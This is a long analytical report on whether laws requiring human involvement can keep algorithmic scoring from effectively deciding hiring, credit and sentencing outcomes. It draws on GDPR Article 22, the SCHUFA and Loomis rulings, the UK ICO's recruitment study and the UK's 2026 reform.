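# Can Regulation Solve the Problem of AI Taking Over Human Decisions?

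## When a machine advises and a human signs

Organisations use AI systems to help decide who gets a job interview, a loan, a welfare payment, a course of treatment or parole. Often the system produces only a score, a ranking or a recommendation, and an employee, official, doctor or judge then makes the decision that counts in law. Legislators, particularly in the European Union, have relied on this human involvement as a safeguard, but how much protection it gives depends on what the human does.

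Suppose 1,000 people apply for an employer's graduate scheme. A system scores the applications and recommends rejecting all but the top 100. A recruiter opens the list and approves it, and the other 900 applicants get rejection emails. The question is whether the recruiter or the system rejected them.

The recruiter's signed approval made the rejections valid, and no email would have gone out without it. It is less clear whether she could have changed the outcome. To do so, she needed the authority to move a candidate above the line, access to the applications as well as the scores, and time to read them. At five minutes each, the 900 rejected applications would take 75 hours to read, or about two working weeks. Even if she could have changed the outcome, her judgement may not have determined it. One way to check is to imagine that the system had mistakenly put a strong candidate among the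 900. If she would have approved that list as readily as the real one, the score determined what happened to that candidate.

### The basic terms

An automated decision is an outcome about a person that a system produces and no human really determines. Decision support is a score, ranking or recommendation given to a human who formally decides. The formal decision-maker is the person whose approval makes the outcome legally valid, whether or not that person determined it. In the example, the recruiter is the formal decision-maker. She is also the reviewer, the human who receives the system's output and can accept or change it. If she departs from the output, her decision is an override. The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to decide about people, and the provider is the company that built or sold the system.

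The same software can support decisions in one office and automate them in another. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gathered evidence from more than 30 employers for its report *Recruitment rewired* and concluded that many of them were probably making automated decisions with tools they regarded as decision support. According to its chapter *Meaningful human involvement*, a reviewer must be able to exercise real influence before the decision takes effect, with the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. Applying the system's output without properly considering whether it was right does not count. The reviewer therefore also needs enough information and time to consider the case. UK law applies special safeguards to decisions made without meaningful human involvement, which it calls "solely automated".

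Rubber-stamping means approving a system's output without considering the case. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output too readily and to look too little for evidence against it. The two often occur together, but a reviewer can rubber-stamp for reasons unrelated to trust in the machine, such as a deadline or a manager who discourages overrides. A reviewer who reads every file carefully can still show automation bias if she sees the system's low score first and then reads the application looking for reasons to explain it.

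The ICO does not count an automatic rejection as a decision if the software only applies a fixed rule and does not evaluate the candidate. For example, employers commonly begin with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the country, and the software removes anyone who answers no. The 1,000 applicants in the example have already passed any such filter.

### In the loop and on the loop

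Writers on AI often speak loosely of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) give both phrases a causal meaning. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can step in to prevent or change them. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

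The two arrangements are adjacent levels on an older scale of automation, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level six the human has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. Baum and Laux argue that this small step changes the kind of role the human has. In the hiring example, the recruiter's screen may look much the same in both cases, but she is in the loop if the rejection emails wait for her click and on the loop if they go out at midnight unless she stops them.

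A person can be in the loop or on it without giving the decision any thought. A recruiter whose sign-off is compulsory is in the loop even if she clicks "approve" without reading. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-prepared monitor on the loop may protect people better than a perfunctory approver in it. This seems right, although timing matters a good deal. Baum and Laux count a monitor as on the loop whether she steps in before the emails go out, when she can still help this year's candidates, or audits the rejections a month later, when she can only change the settings for the next intake.

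The ICO does not accept design work as meaningful involvement, because it cannot alter a specific outcome. An employer therefore could not meet that standard by pointing out that its own staff decided how much weight the score should give to traits such as adaptability. Those staff influenced who got through, but they set the weights long before anyone applied, without considering any of the 900 people.

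### Three recruiters

In the first case, a recruiter reads all 1,000 files and agrees with the system every time. The ICO describes a similar case, in which a recruiter goes through every score, profile and set of answers, has CVs and other material to hand, and then decides on each candidate. It regards this as meaningful human involvement. The lack of overrides does not change that, since the system may be accurate or the recruiter may look for the same qualities. The system gave her decision support, because she had a fair chance of noticing if it had misplaced a strong candidate.

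It is still unclear how independent the recruiter's judgement was. Baum and Laux distinguish people who could in principle have reached the same judgement by other means from people who could not have reached it without the system's picture of the case. They treat this as a matter of degree, with examples ranging from a judge who weighs a risk score alongside her own legal reasoning to a surgeon who sees tissue through a computer-generated overlay. A recruiter with complete files is closer to the judge, but years of working with the same scores might move her towards the surgeon's position, as Baum and Laux suggest happens to analysts after long exposure to a predictive model.

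A recruiter who approves the list unread is formally the decision-maker for 900 automated decisions. Her records look the same as her careful colleague's, with the same list, the same signature and no overrides. A perfect rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence of whether a recruiter reviewed the list. To tell the two apart, an outsider would have to know which files each of them opened and for how long, or add some errors to the list and see who caught them.

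The recruiter who reads only the highest-ranked files is harder to classify, and probably more typical. Suppose she opens the top 100 files, rejects 40 of those candidates and interviews the other 60, but never opens the remaining 900. In a similar example from the ICO, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review all the scores, but he concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red rejections solely automated decisions because he has rubber-stamped them. It frequently saw evidence that hiring managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

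One hiring round can thus contain both kinds of decision. The recruiter decided on the 100 candidates above the line with machine support, while the decisions on the 900 below it were automated. If the employer treats everyone the recruiter does not pick as rejected, she is in the loop for the people she invites and at most on the loop for the rest, who are rejected unless she intervenes.

She also corrects the system's errors in only one direction. She can reject a weak candidate it overrated, but nobody reads the file of a strong candidate it underrated. Yet she overrode the system in 40% of the files she opened, so anyone who judged reviewers by their overrides would rate her well above the colleague who read every file and agreed with the system.

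### The dilemma

An organisation that lets the system decide gives up human control over the individual case, but one that keeps a human may preserve only the form of control, since all three recruiters sign. In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto argue that EU technology law's provisions for human involvement often risk creating the appearance of oversight without the substance, and that the humans involved sometimes serve only as "warm bodies".

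Part of the trouble is economic, because employers buy these tools when they cannot, or would rather not, read every application. In its *Key findings*, the ICO gives the example of a company with around 10,000 applications for 100 roles, and reports a tension between efficiency and meaningful involvement that was most noticeable when employers rejected people. Reading every file would restore the human decision but use up much of the time the tool saved. The employer would keep some benefits, such as a consistent set of evidence on each candidate, but perhaps not the benefit it bought the tool for. The employer could compromise by reading a random sample of the low-ranked files. That could show whether the system makes many mistakes, but most of those files would still go unread, and the ICO expects meaningful involvement for every candidate if the employer wants to treat the process as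 decision support.

A nominal human sign-off may even leave people worse off than open automation would. The ICO found that employers who believed a human was deciding had not put in place the specific safeguards that UK law requires for automated decisions, although many had ordinary procedures for candidates to contest the result.

### How common automated decisions are

Nobody has a good count of how many businesses use automated decision-making, and the available counts depend heavily on the question asked. In the UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026), 5% of businesses that handled digitised data and used AI reported any automated decision-making, rising to 8% among large businesses. Since 41% of businesses with digitised data used AI, this would be about 2% of all businesses with digitised data, if those without AI made no automated decisions. In the previous edition,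 the figures were about 1% overall and 10% among large businesses. The two editions don't show a trend because the earlier question went to all businesses with digitised data and the later one only to those using AI.

The definition matters more than the change of sample. The 2026 survey covered tools that "make decisions automatically without human involvement", so an employer whose recruiter approves a list without reading it could truthfully say it has none. In its draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the ICO notes that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics", which keeps them out of the count. It infers that the low figures reflect some human involvement in these systems rather than an absence of automation. It also cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked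 automated outputs and 67% reported significant checking. Both figures are self-reported, and some organisations may have counted ticking a box beside a score as a check.

Surveys that define automated decisions more loosely produce much higher figures. Zinc, which sells background checks, surveyed 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff and reported that 37% automated rejections entirely. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) recorded some degree of automated decision-making in 55% of all AI uses, but the ICO, drawing on the same survey, describes only 2% of such uses as fully autonomous.

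The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises financial firms, repeated the survey in 2026 and found that 86% of 196 firms used AI. *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that most of the AI agents in use (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) recommended actions while humans kept responsibility for deciding. Only 2% of respondents had deployed agents with broad autonomy. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that most of the detail comes from 105 firms that answered in full, so the results describe those firms and not the whole sector. A human who keeps responsibility may still act like any of the three recruiters.

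Central government has a public register of algorithmic tools, which listed more than 100 systems by November 2025, including tools for scoring risk in Universal Credit claims and for choosing whom to investigate over tax. Departments must register any tool that significantly influences decisions, even if an official signs the final decision. However, the register does not show how many people each tool affects.

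The ICO's work on recruitment comes closest to checking the labels themselves. As its *Introduction* explains, the ICO contacted 37 employers during 2025, met 16 and corresponded with 21, and saw demonstrations of some of the tools. Most of the employers thought they were probably not making automated decisions, and the ICO judged that 16 of the 37 probably were. It had picked employers that already seemed likely to use such tools and relied on information they volunteered, so the proportion is weak evidence about employers in general.

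## The argument that regulation can solve the problem

Legislators in many countries have responded to automated decisions by requiring a person to make or at least check them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) collects their statements. When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, it described human oversight, together with other safeguards, as "strictly necessary to mitigate the risks to fundamental rights and safety posed by AI". Canada's government tells federal agencies that "the final decision must be made by a human" when a decision is likely to have a high impact. Washington State allows public agencies to use facial recognition in high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review".

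Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a tool that estimates how likely a child is to end up in care within two years. Staff see the score when they choose which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. The county has said that the tool has "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because its workers are willing to use their discretion.

This reasoning has considerable merit. Software applies the same standard to every case, but it copes badly with circumstances its designers did not foresee, which a person may notice. People also have long practice in asking human decision-makers for reasons and finding faults in those reasons. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) criticise much of this regulation in *Humans in the Loop*, but even they accept that a well-designed combination of people and software could draw on the strengths of both.

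Few authors say this is easy. The Commission called oversight necessary but did not say it was enough. In *Regulating for “humans-in-the-loop”*, an article for the European Corporate Governance Institute, Columbia law professor Talia Gillis describes the requirement that humans keep the authority to decide as "an emerging pillar of AI regulation", but she leaves open whether it achieves its purpose. Policymakers assume that a human signature settles the matter more often than anyone defends that idea.

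### Five premises

None of these authors or bodies sets the argument out step by step. The five premises below are this report's reconstruction of what must be true if requiring a human decision is to solve the problem.

1. Courts and regulators can tell which decisions a machine makes.
2. Legislators can say what a human must do for a decision to be theirs.
3. People under that duty will do it.
4. Regulators or courts find breaches, and breaches cost enough to deter.
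5. A real human decision secures what the rule is for.

In the graduate scheme with 1,000 applicants, premise 1 requires a regulator to distinguish the careful recruiter from the one who approved the list without reading it. Premise 2 requires a rule that tells a recruiter whether she must open all 900 low-ranked files or may read a sample. She then has to follow the rule, even under her manager's deadline. If she doesn't, someone has to find out, and the likely penalty has to outweigh the 75 hours of reading the employer saved. Once she has read the files, her decisions have to achieve what the legislator wanted, such as a fair chance for a strong candidate whom the system underrated.

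Premises 3 and 4 can partly compensate for each other. Conscientious reviewers need little policing, and heavy fines can motivate reluctant ones. But fines cannot make reviewers catch errors they are unable to see, so the argument is weaker if reviewers fail because of inability rather than laziness.

Saying that regulation solves the problem "easily" also implies that known rules are enough and that following them costs little. Someone could accept all five premises and still reject "easily", for instance because checking on reviewers properly would cost too much.

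### How widely governments have adopted the approach

Green searched for laws and bills, guidance from governments or bodies they appointed, and material on two controversial kinds of American risk assessment, those used in criminal justice and the Allegheny County tool. He found 41 documents with official mandates or guidance on how people should oversee public-sector algorithms, and sorted them by the principle each one stressed most.

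| Approach | Laws and bills | Guidance | Documents on US risk tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict solely automated decisions | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Stress human discretion | 1 | 3 | 10 | 14 |
| Require meaningful human input | 2 | 5 | 0 | 7 |

The largest group is modelled on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Argentina, Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa have similar default prohibitions. Laws or bills in Brazil, Uganda, Bahrain and Québec permit such decisions but give people protections. Twelve of the documents include a right to request human review of an automated decision.

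The survey is good evidence that the approach has spread, but weaker evidence of how common each variant is. Green picked the American risk tools because they were controversial, and they account for ten of the 14 documents on discretion. Many of the laws also follow the GDPR's wording, so the 20 restrictions on solely automated decisions do not reflect 20 independent judgements that such restrictions work.

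The variants rely on different premises. A restriction on solely automated decisions relies mainly on premise 1, because a deployer can avoid the restriction by showing that a human took part. The requirement for meaningful input is meant to make premise 2 true, though Green found no document that precisely defines "meaningful". All three variants largely take premise 3 for granted. According to Green, policymakers who call for oversight rarely cite evidence that it advances the rights they invoke, and when they do cite research on how people work with algorithms, they usually express reservations about it.

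### Sentencing in Wisconsin

The first version of the claim has a better chance of holding in criminal sentencing than in most workplaces, because a judge has a file on the defendant, hears the defence lawyer, gives reasons in public and knows that a higher court may review them. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) illustrates the argument in this setting.

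Prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that compares a defendant with a larger group and rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three of its scales, which cover pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the risk assessment, the seriousness of the crime, and Loomis's history, including his record under supervision. Loomis received a total of six years of confinement and five of supervision.

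Loomis argued that the scores had denied him due process. He could not check how COMPAS had weighed the facts about him because its maker, Northpointe, treated the method as a trade secret. He also objected that the scores described groups and took account of gender. The court rejected the appeal. It held that Loomis could verify the answers about his criminal record that went into the scores, and that gender made the predictions more accurate. It conceded more on group data. It accepted that due process problems would arise if the score were the determinative factor in a sentence, and it relied on judges' discretion to prevent them.

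The court therefore set conditions. A judge may consider a risk score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and may not treat it as decisive in judging whether the person can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Reports that contain COMPAS scores must carry written warnings, including that the method is secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had questioned whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.

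This ruling relies on all five premises. The court treated the sentence as the judge's own because the score had not determined it, and it told judges what they must do to keep their sentences their own. It expected them to comply and relied on appeals to catch those who did not. It also trusted their discretion to produce a sentence that fits the individual, as due process demands.

Premise 4 looks weakest here. The main evidence that the score had not determined the sentence was the trial judge's statement, at a later hearing, that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without it. He may well have been right, since Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if it had not referred to COMPAS. But a judge who had been swayed by the score without noticing would have said the same thing, and Wisconsin law requires a defendant to prove by clear and convincing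 evidence that a judge relied on an improper factor.

Two members of the court wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to assess the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She added that her colleagues had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how COMPAS worked and had got few answers, after the court had refused a brief from Northpointe. A trial judge with a full calendar is unlikely to learn more about the tool than they did.

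Green thinks the ruling contradicts itself, since a score that may never alter a sentence is useless, and one that improves sentencing must alter some sentences. The court could partly answer him by reading "determinative" to mean that the score settled the matter alone, since a judge could then still let it tip a close case. However, the court defended Loomis's sentence on the ground that the judge would have imposed it without the score, and by that stricter test a score that tips a close case is determinative. In Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, the law professor Christopher Slobogin said that, other things being equal, a high score makes a defendant much less likely to get the minimum sentence.

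### Which premises the doubters attack

Green mainly disputes premise 3. He concludes from experiments and field studies that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. He also disputes premise 1, because any nominal human involvement is enough to avoid a rule against solely automated decisions if the rule is read literally. He objects to premise 5 because even a reviewer who caught every error could not fix a system that is unjust when it works correctly, as critics say police facial recognition is.

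He also worries about who takes the blame. Austria's public employment service praised the precision of an algorithm that informed what help job seekers received. When critics objected, it described the same algorithm as a mere "second opinion" for human staff to review. An organisation can then take credit when the system works and blame its staff when it fails.

Crootof and her co-authors concentrate on premises 2 and 3. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after the lists engineers once made of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A legislator who reasons from such a list adds a human to make up for the machine's weaknesses but overlooks how the two will affect each other. In the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators took actions that uncovered the reactor core while a faulty instrument showed an open valve as closed and no instrument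 showed whether water covered the core. A rule requiring an operator to be present would not have helped. Crootof and colleagues also list nine roles that a human in the loop might play, such as correcting errors, giving reasons, protecting dignity or slowing things down. Unless the law specifies which roles a reviewer should play, she cannot know whether she has done her duty. The three authors disagree about how far to trust algorithms, which makes their agreement on this point more persuasive.

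*Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) makes the most direct attack on premise 1. It distinguishes whether a human has real influence over a case from whether one appears to. It calls a human presence without influence "skeuomorphic humanity", after design features that imitate an older object, like the shutter click of a phone camera. One example is a clerk at a vehicle registration office who turns away a motorist for bringing proof of insurance in digital form and has no power to make an exception. The motorist sees a person and may waste time pleading with the clerk. Humans can also be involved without appearing to be, as when an expenses app that advertised automatic scanning sent receipts to human workers. These false appearances also bear on premise 4, because people who misunderstand how an organisation reached a decision lose a fair opportunity to contest it.

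Schwemer and Koivisto's complaint about "warm bodies" challenges premise 2 by criticising how EU technology law has tried to satisfy it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly faults UK and EU law for concentrating on certain arrangements that may not achieve the intended results. It adds that failures are often outside the reviewer's control, so blaming her can amount to scapegoating.

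Gillis gives a reason to doubt premise 5 even when the human really makes the decision. In a formal model she built with Jann Spiess and Bryce McLaughlin, removing protected characteristics such as race or sex from an algorithm's inputs can fail to reduce disparities between groups, or even widen them, if a biased person makes the final decision. Yet the rules that put a human in charge mostly require tests of the algorithm alone.

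### Relying on the law that already exists

The second version of the claim avoids much of this dispute. It holds that existing law binds the organisation whether a person or an AI system made the decision. Suppose the graduate scheme's scores put women at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to the job. A rejected candidate could bring a discrimination claim against the employer without showing whether the recruiter had read her file. This version does not need premises 1 to 3, because the employer's liability does not depend on who decided. It still needs premise 4 and a counterpart to premise 5, that the existing rules cover the harms that matter.

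Richard Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Elena Abrusci come close to this position in *Automated Decision-Making and the Challenge of Implementing Existing Laws* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Responding to calls for a new human right not to be subject to automated decisions, they doubt that it would add anything to the law on data protection, discrimination and human rights. In their view, existing laws are "far from deficient in being capable of providing sufficient regulation". They point out that new legislation takes years to pass and more years to interpret, and that the technology may have changed by the time it applies. Lawyers still disagree about what privacy requires in practice after decades of privacy law, and a new right would probably start the same arguments.

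However, some existing law depends on whether a human or a machine made the decision, including Article 22 of the GDPR, which is part of data protection law. This version of the argument therefore has to rest mainly on duties that apply to any decision.

Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Abrusci do not present regulation as an easy solution either. They want thorough impact assessments, public bodies with the power to monitor compliance, and a say in design for the people affected. For example, workers should help to design a system that monitors them for theft, so that it allows for their need to eat, rest and use the toilet. They warn that governments that fail to increase the budgets for this work may leave people exposed to harm from automated decisions. They also expect complicated rules to burden small firms more than the large technology companies that already dominate the market.

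## Laws against decisions made solely by machines

The oldest legal response to automated decisions is to prohibit them unless a human takes part. France's 1978 data protection law barred public bodies and companies from making decisions that assessed a person's behaviour solely from an automated profile. The EU adopted a similar rule in its 1995 Data Protection Directive and kept it in Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. These rules rely on the first premise, that courts and regulators can tell which decisions a machine makes.

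### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the final say on what EU law means, first interpreted the article in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)* (Noguera, 2024) reprints the judgment with a commentary. The Court held that the article applies only if three conditions are all met.

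The law applies only if there is a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but according to one of its recitals (the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law) a decision "may include a measure". The Court concluded that the term covers many kinds of act that affect a person. In the graduate scheme with 1,000 applicants, each rejection is clearly a decision. It is less clear whether the score behind the rejection is also a decision, and the outcome of the SCHUFA case depended on that question.

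The rule applies only to decisions that rest solely on automated processing. Read literally, it excludes any decision with human involvement, but the EU's data protection authorities advised in 2017 guidelines that a token human gesture does not count. The article itself does not say how much a person has to do.

Finally, the decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree. Stopping someone's welfare payment has a legal effect. The recital's examples of similar effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention", so the 900 graduate rejections would qualify.

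Article 22 allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them, or when the person has explicitly consented. An employer would struggle to use any of these exceptions with confidence. Recruiters can read applications, so it is debatable whether software is "necessary" for hiring. Few laws authorise automated hiring. Consent must be freely given, and an applicant may not feel free to refuse if she fears that refusing will hurt her chances.

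An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards, and in SCHUFA the Court held that these include at least the same three. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. People can also ask for information about the logic of an automated decision, which is what the claimant in SCHUFA wanted.

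### Why employers gain from adding a signature

If a human takes part before a decision is made, that can remove the decision from Article 22 altogether. When the article does apply, having a human reconsider the decision afterwards is a safeguard for the person it protects.

Suppose the graduate employer automated its rejections openly. It would have to find an exception that applies, tell the candidates what it was doing and reconsider any candidate who asked. If 5% of the 900 rejected candidates asked, and each file took five minutes, the reviews would take just under four hours. Reading all 900 files before rejecting anyone would take 75 hours. A recruiter who approves the list unread needs perhaps a minute, and if nobody checks how she did it, the employer appears to owe the candidates none of these safeguards.

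Under the 2017 guidelines, the unread list would still count as automated decisions. Her signature helps the employer only by making an inquiry less likely. Still, many companies seem to have thought the signature was enough. Noguera writes that before the SCHUFA ruling, companies believed that having a human at the last step of a credit application kept Article 22 from applying, even if the decision relied heavily on an automatic score.

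Article 22 may still have persuaded some organisations to give reviewers the time and power to decide, which would be an achievement. But doing so costs far more than having someone sign off on the machine's decisions, and until someone checks, organisations that do either appear to have complied.

### The refused loan

The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA estimates how likely someone is to repay by assigning them to a group of people with similar characteristics and looking at how that group behaved. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held about her and to erase some entries she said were wrong.

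SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It would not disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It also said that it merely sent information to its customers, and that the customers made the decisions about contracts.

In October 2018 OQ complained to the data protection commissioner for the German state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court found that a bank almost always refuses a consumer's loan application if the score is too low. In its view, the score normally determined whether a lender would make a contract with someone, and on what terms. It asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

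The Court of Justice took the case over SCHUFA's objection that it had given OQ enough information and had since erased the score.

The Wiesbaden court had noticed that SCHUFA's defence would leave people like OQ without protection if it succeeded. SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of an automated decision because it would not have made one. The bank might have to explain, but could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court of Justice agreed that this would be a gap in legal protection, and added that organisations could circumvent Article 22 if courts treated the score as mere preparation for the bank's decision.

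The Court ruled on 7 December 2023, more than five years after OQ's complaint. It held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it automatically calculates how likely someone is to meet future payments, if a third party "draws strongly" on the result to make, carry out or end a contract with that person. The Court considered the law's three conditions in turn. It found the word "decision" broad enough to include a score. All sides agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal characteristics, and the Wiesbaden court had described the calculation as automated in its question. The score also affected people significantly, because banks almost always refused those who scored too low.

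The Court also held that Article 22 lays down "a prohibition in principle", which applies even if no one invokes it. An agency in SCHUFA's position therefore breaks the law unless an exception covers its scores. The only possible exception before the Wiesbaden court was a German statute on scoring. The judges there had serious doubts about the statute, partly because it regulates how companies use scores and not how agencies produce them. The Court of Justice left them to decide whether it qualified as an exception.

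### What the Court did with the human

According to Noguera, a bank employee made the final decision to refuse the loan. The Court treated the score as the decision and found that no human had been involved at that stage. It did not examine what the employee had done, and the employee's later approval could not turn the score into a human decision.

This works well against nominal human review, because the claimant does not have to show that the reviewer was careless. But the Court did not say how little a reviewer must contribute before the decision she signs is itself solely automated. It mentioned the bank's own decision only hypothetically, when it pointed out that the bank could not have explained the score in any case.

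*ECJ ruling on SCHUFA scoring system*, a commentary published by the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, concludes that a company cannot claim to have a human on the loop if that human substantially relies on automated results. This would be a sensible rule, and it fits the Court's concern about circumvention, but it goes further than the judgment. The Court made the credit agency responsible for its score without deciding whether the bank had also made an automated decision.

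It is also unclear how far the ruling covers an organisation that produces its own scores. The Court stressed that three parties were involved and that the lender did not know how the score worked. An employer that scores its own applicants is usually responsible for both the score and the rejection, so it cannot send candidates elsewhere for an explanation. Its scores could still fall within the broad meaning of "decision", and Noguera expects the ruling to affect employment, housing, insurance and health care. An employer could reply that the Court was closing a gap that arises when one company produces the score and another acts on it, whereas the employer does both.

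### How strongly, and who could prove it

The Court described the score's influence in several ways: the lender "draws strongly" on it, it plays "a determining role", and a low score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". The last phrase described the facts found in Wiesbaden and is not necessarily the minimum influence required. The Court gave no guidance for a lender that refuses 70% of low scorers, or for one that combines the score with five other factors and gives it the most weight.

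Even a very high refusal rate among applicants with low scores can be hard to interpret. Suppose 200 of a bank's loan applicants score below its usual threshold and the bank refuses 195 of them, or 97.5%, which most people would call almost all. Suppose also that a loan officer separately checks each applicant's income and debts, and that 180 of the 195 would have failed those checks whatever their score. The score then changed the outcome for at most 15 people. A court that looked at the refusal rate would find that the bank relied heavily on the score, but it might not if it asked how many outcomes the score had changed.

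The same problem arises for the recruiter who reads all 1,000 graduate applications and agrees with the system every time, because she rejects the same candidates as her colleague who approves the list unread. If courts infer reliance from the rate of agreement alone, they will treat the system's scores as decisions even when an employer reviews applications carefully. That may be tolerable for the candidates, who would gain some safeguards, but it would remove the employer's legal reason to pay for careful reading.

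A decision-maker can also rely more on low scores than on high ones. The recruiter who opens only the top 100 files rejects every candidate with a low score, but only 40 of those with a high score. The finding in SCHUFA concerned only scores that were too low, so a court could treat the 900 low scores as automated decisions and the 100 high ones as advice.

An applicant has little chance of establishing any of this alone, because she knows only that one lender refused her once. To show how strongly the lender relies on scores, she would need its decisions on many other people, ideally including some with similar finances and different scores. OQ did not have to produce such evidence, because the Court of Justice took the Wiesbaden court's finding as given. The lender was not a party to the case, which was between OQ and the state of Hesse, with SCHUFA intervening. The Hebrew University of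 Jerusalem commentary fairly describes the test as depending on what "can be empirically inferred" about the person who receives the score, but the ruling did not settle who must supply the data.

The credit agency has a similar difficulty, because its legal duties depend on how lenders use its score. The score is a decision when a lender follows it, but may not be when a lender gives it little weight. The lenders hold the records of how they use it. The agency could ask them for refusal rates or set terms of use in its contracts, but a lender that wants to stay under the lighter rules has a reason to describe the score as one factor among many.

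### What the UK regulator found among employers

OQ's case reached a court because she kept asking questions. Most rejected applicants do not, so it matters whether organisations classify their own decisions correctly. The ICO's recruitment study, published in March 2026, is the best available evidence on this. The ICO judged that 16 of the 37 employers in the study were probably making automated decisions, although most of the 37 had thought they were not.

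The ICO gathered its evidence between March 2025 and January 2026 through what it describes as voluntary engagement, not an audit or investigation. It learned what employers said about their processes and what some of their tools could do, but not how often recruiters opened a file before rejecting someone. The ICO chose employers that seemed likely to use automation, but employers that agree to talk to their regulator may also be more careful than those that decline, which would partly offset the effect of that choice.

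Throughout this period, Britain still had its own copy of Article 22, with the same prohibition and similar exceptions, and the rule was nearly seven years old when the conversations began. An employer that did not think it was making automated decisions had no reason to look for an exception, so some of these employers may have been breaking the prohibition without knowing it. The ICO did not say so and only called for more safeguards.

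The first premise holds when someone with access to the facts looks into a particular process. Defenders of the prohibition can cite SCHUFA, where the Court looked past a human's formal approval to how the decision was actually made. It could do so because a determined claimant had brought the case and a lower court had established how banks behaved. The ICO could also tell automated decisions from human ones, at least provisionally, once employers had described their processes to it. The premise is much weaker as a description of everyday practice, where the deployer classifies its own decisions and gains by calling them human. Critics can cite the recruitment study, in which these classifications had gone largely unexamined until the regulator asked. The law can correct a wrong classification, as SCHUFA shows, but 16 employers in a study of 37 had misclassified decisions, which is a lot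 for a rule that old.

### Britain gives up the general prohibition

On 5 February 2026 the UK replaced its version of Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new law generally permits significant decisions made solely by automated means, subject to safeguards, whereas the old law prohibited them with listed exceptions.

Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who judges this must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Parliament thus put into statute what the European guidelines of 2017 had only advised, that token human involvement is not enough. Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health, ethnic origin or religious belief. Article 22C requires the organisation to tell people about the decision and to let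 them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Article 22D allows ministers to specify by regulation which cases do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement.

The graduate employer no longer needs to show that automated rejection is necessary for a contract, or that candidates consented. It can reject 900 people automatically if it uses no sensitive data, has an ordinary legal basis for handling the applications, and offers the candidates the safeguards. This makes it easier for employers to be honest about automation, because one that used to add a recruiter's signature when it could not find an exception no longer has that reason to.

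An employer still has another reason to call its tool decision support. The safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions, so an employer that uses this label appears to avoid all four duties. The new definition makes the label harder to defend against a challenge, but does not make a challenge more likely. Many employers in the ICO's study had probably misjudged their own processes, and a more permissive rule will not correct that mistake unless they re-examine them.

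Allowing automated decisions has some public support. People whom the ICO surveyed accepted that automation could make recruitment fairer and more consistent, and they were generally comfortable with software that filters CVs. They were warier of tools that profile candidates, such as online behavioural assessments, and worried that automation might bring new biases. The new articles do not distinguish between filtering and profiling, except where sensitive data are involved. They also leave more to the candidate, because their safeguards mostly help people who object after being rejected. Under the prohibition, an employer had to justify automation before rejecting anyone.

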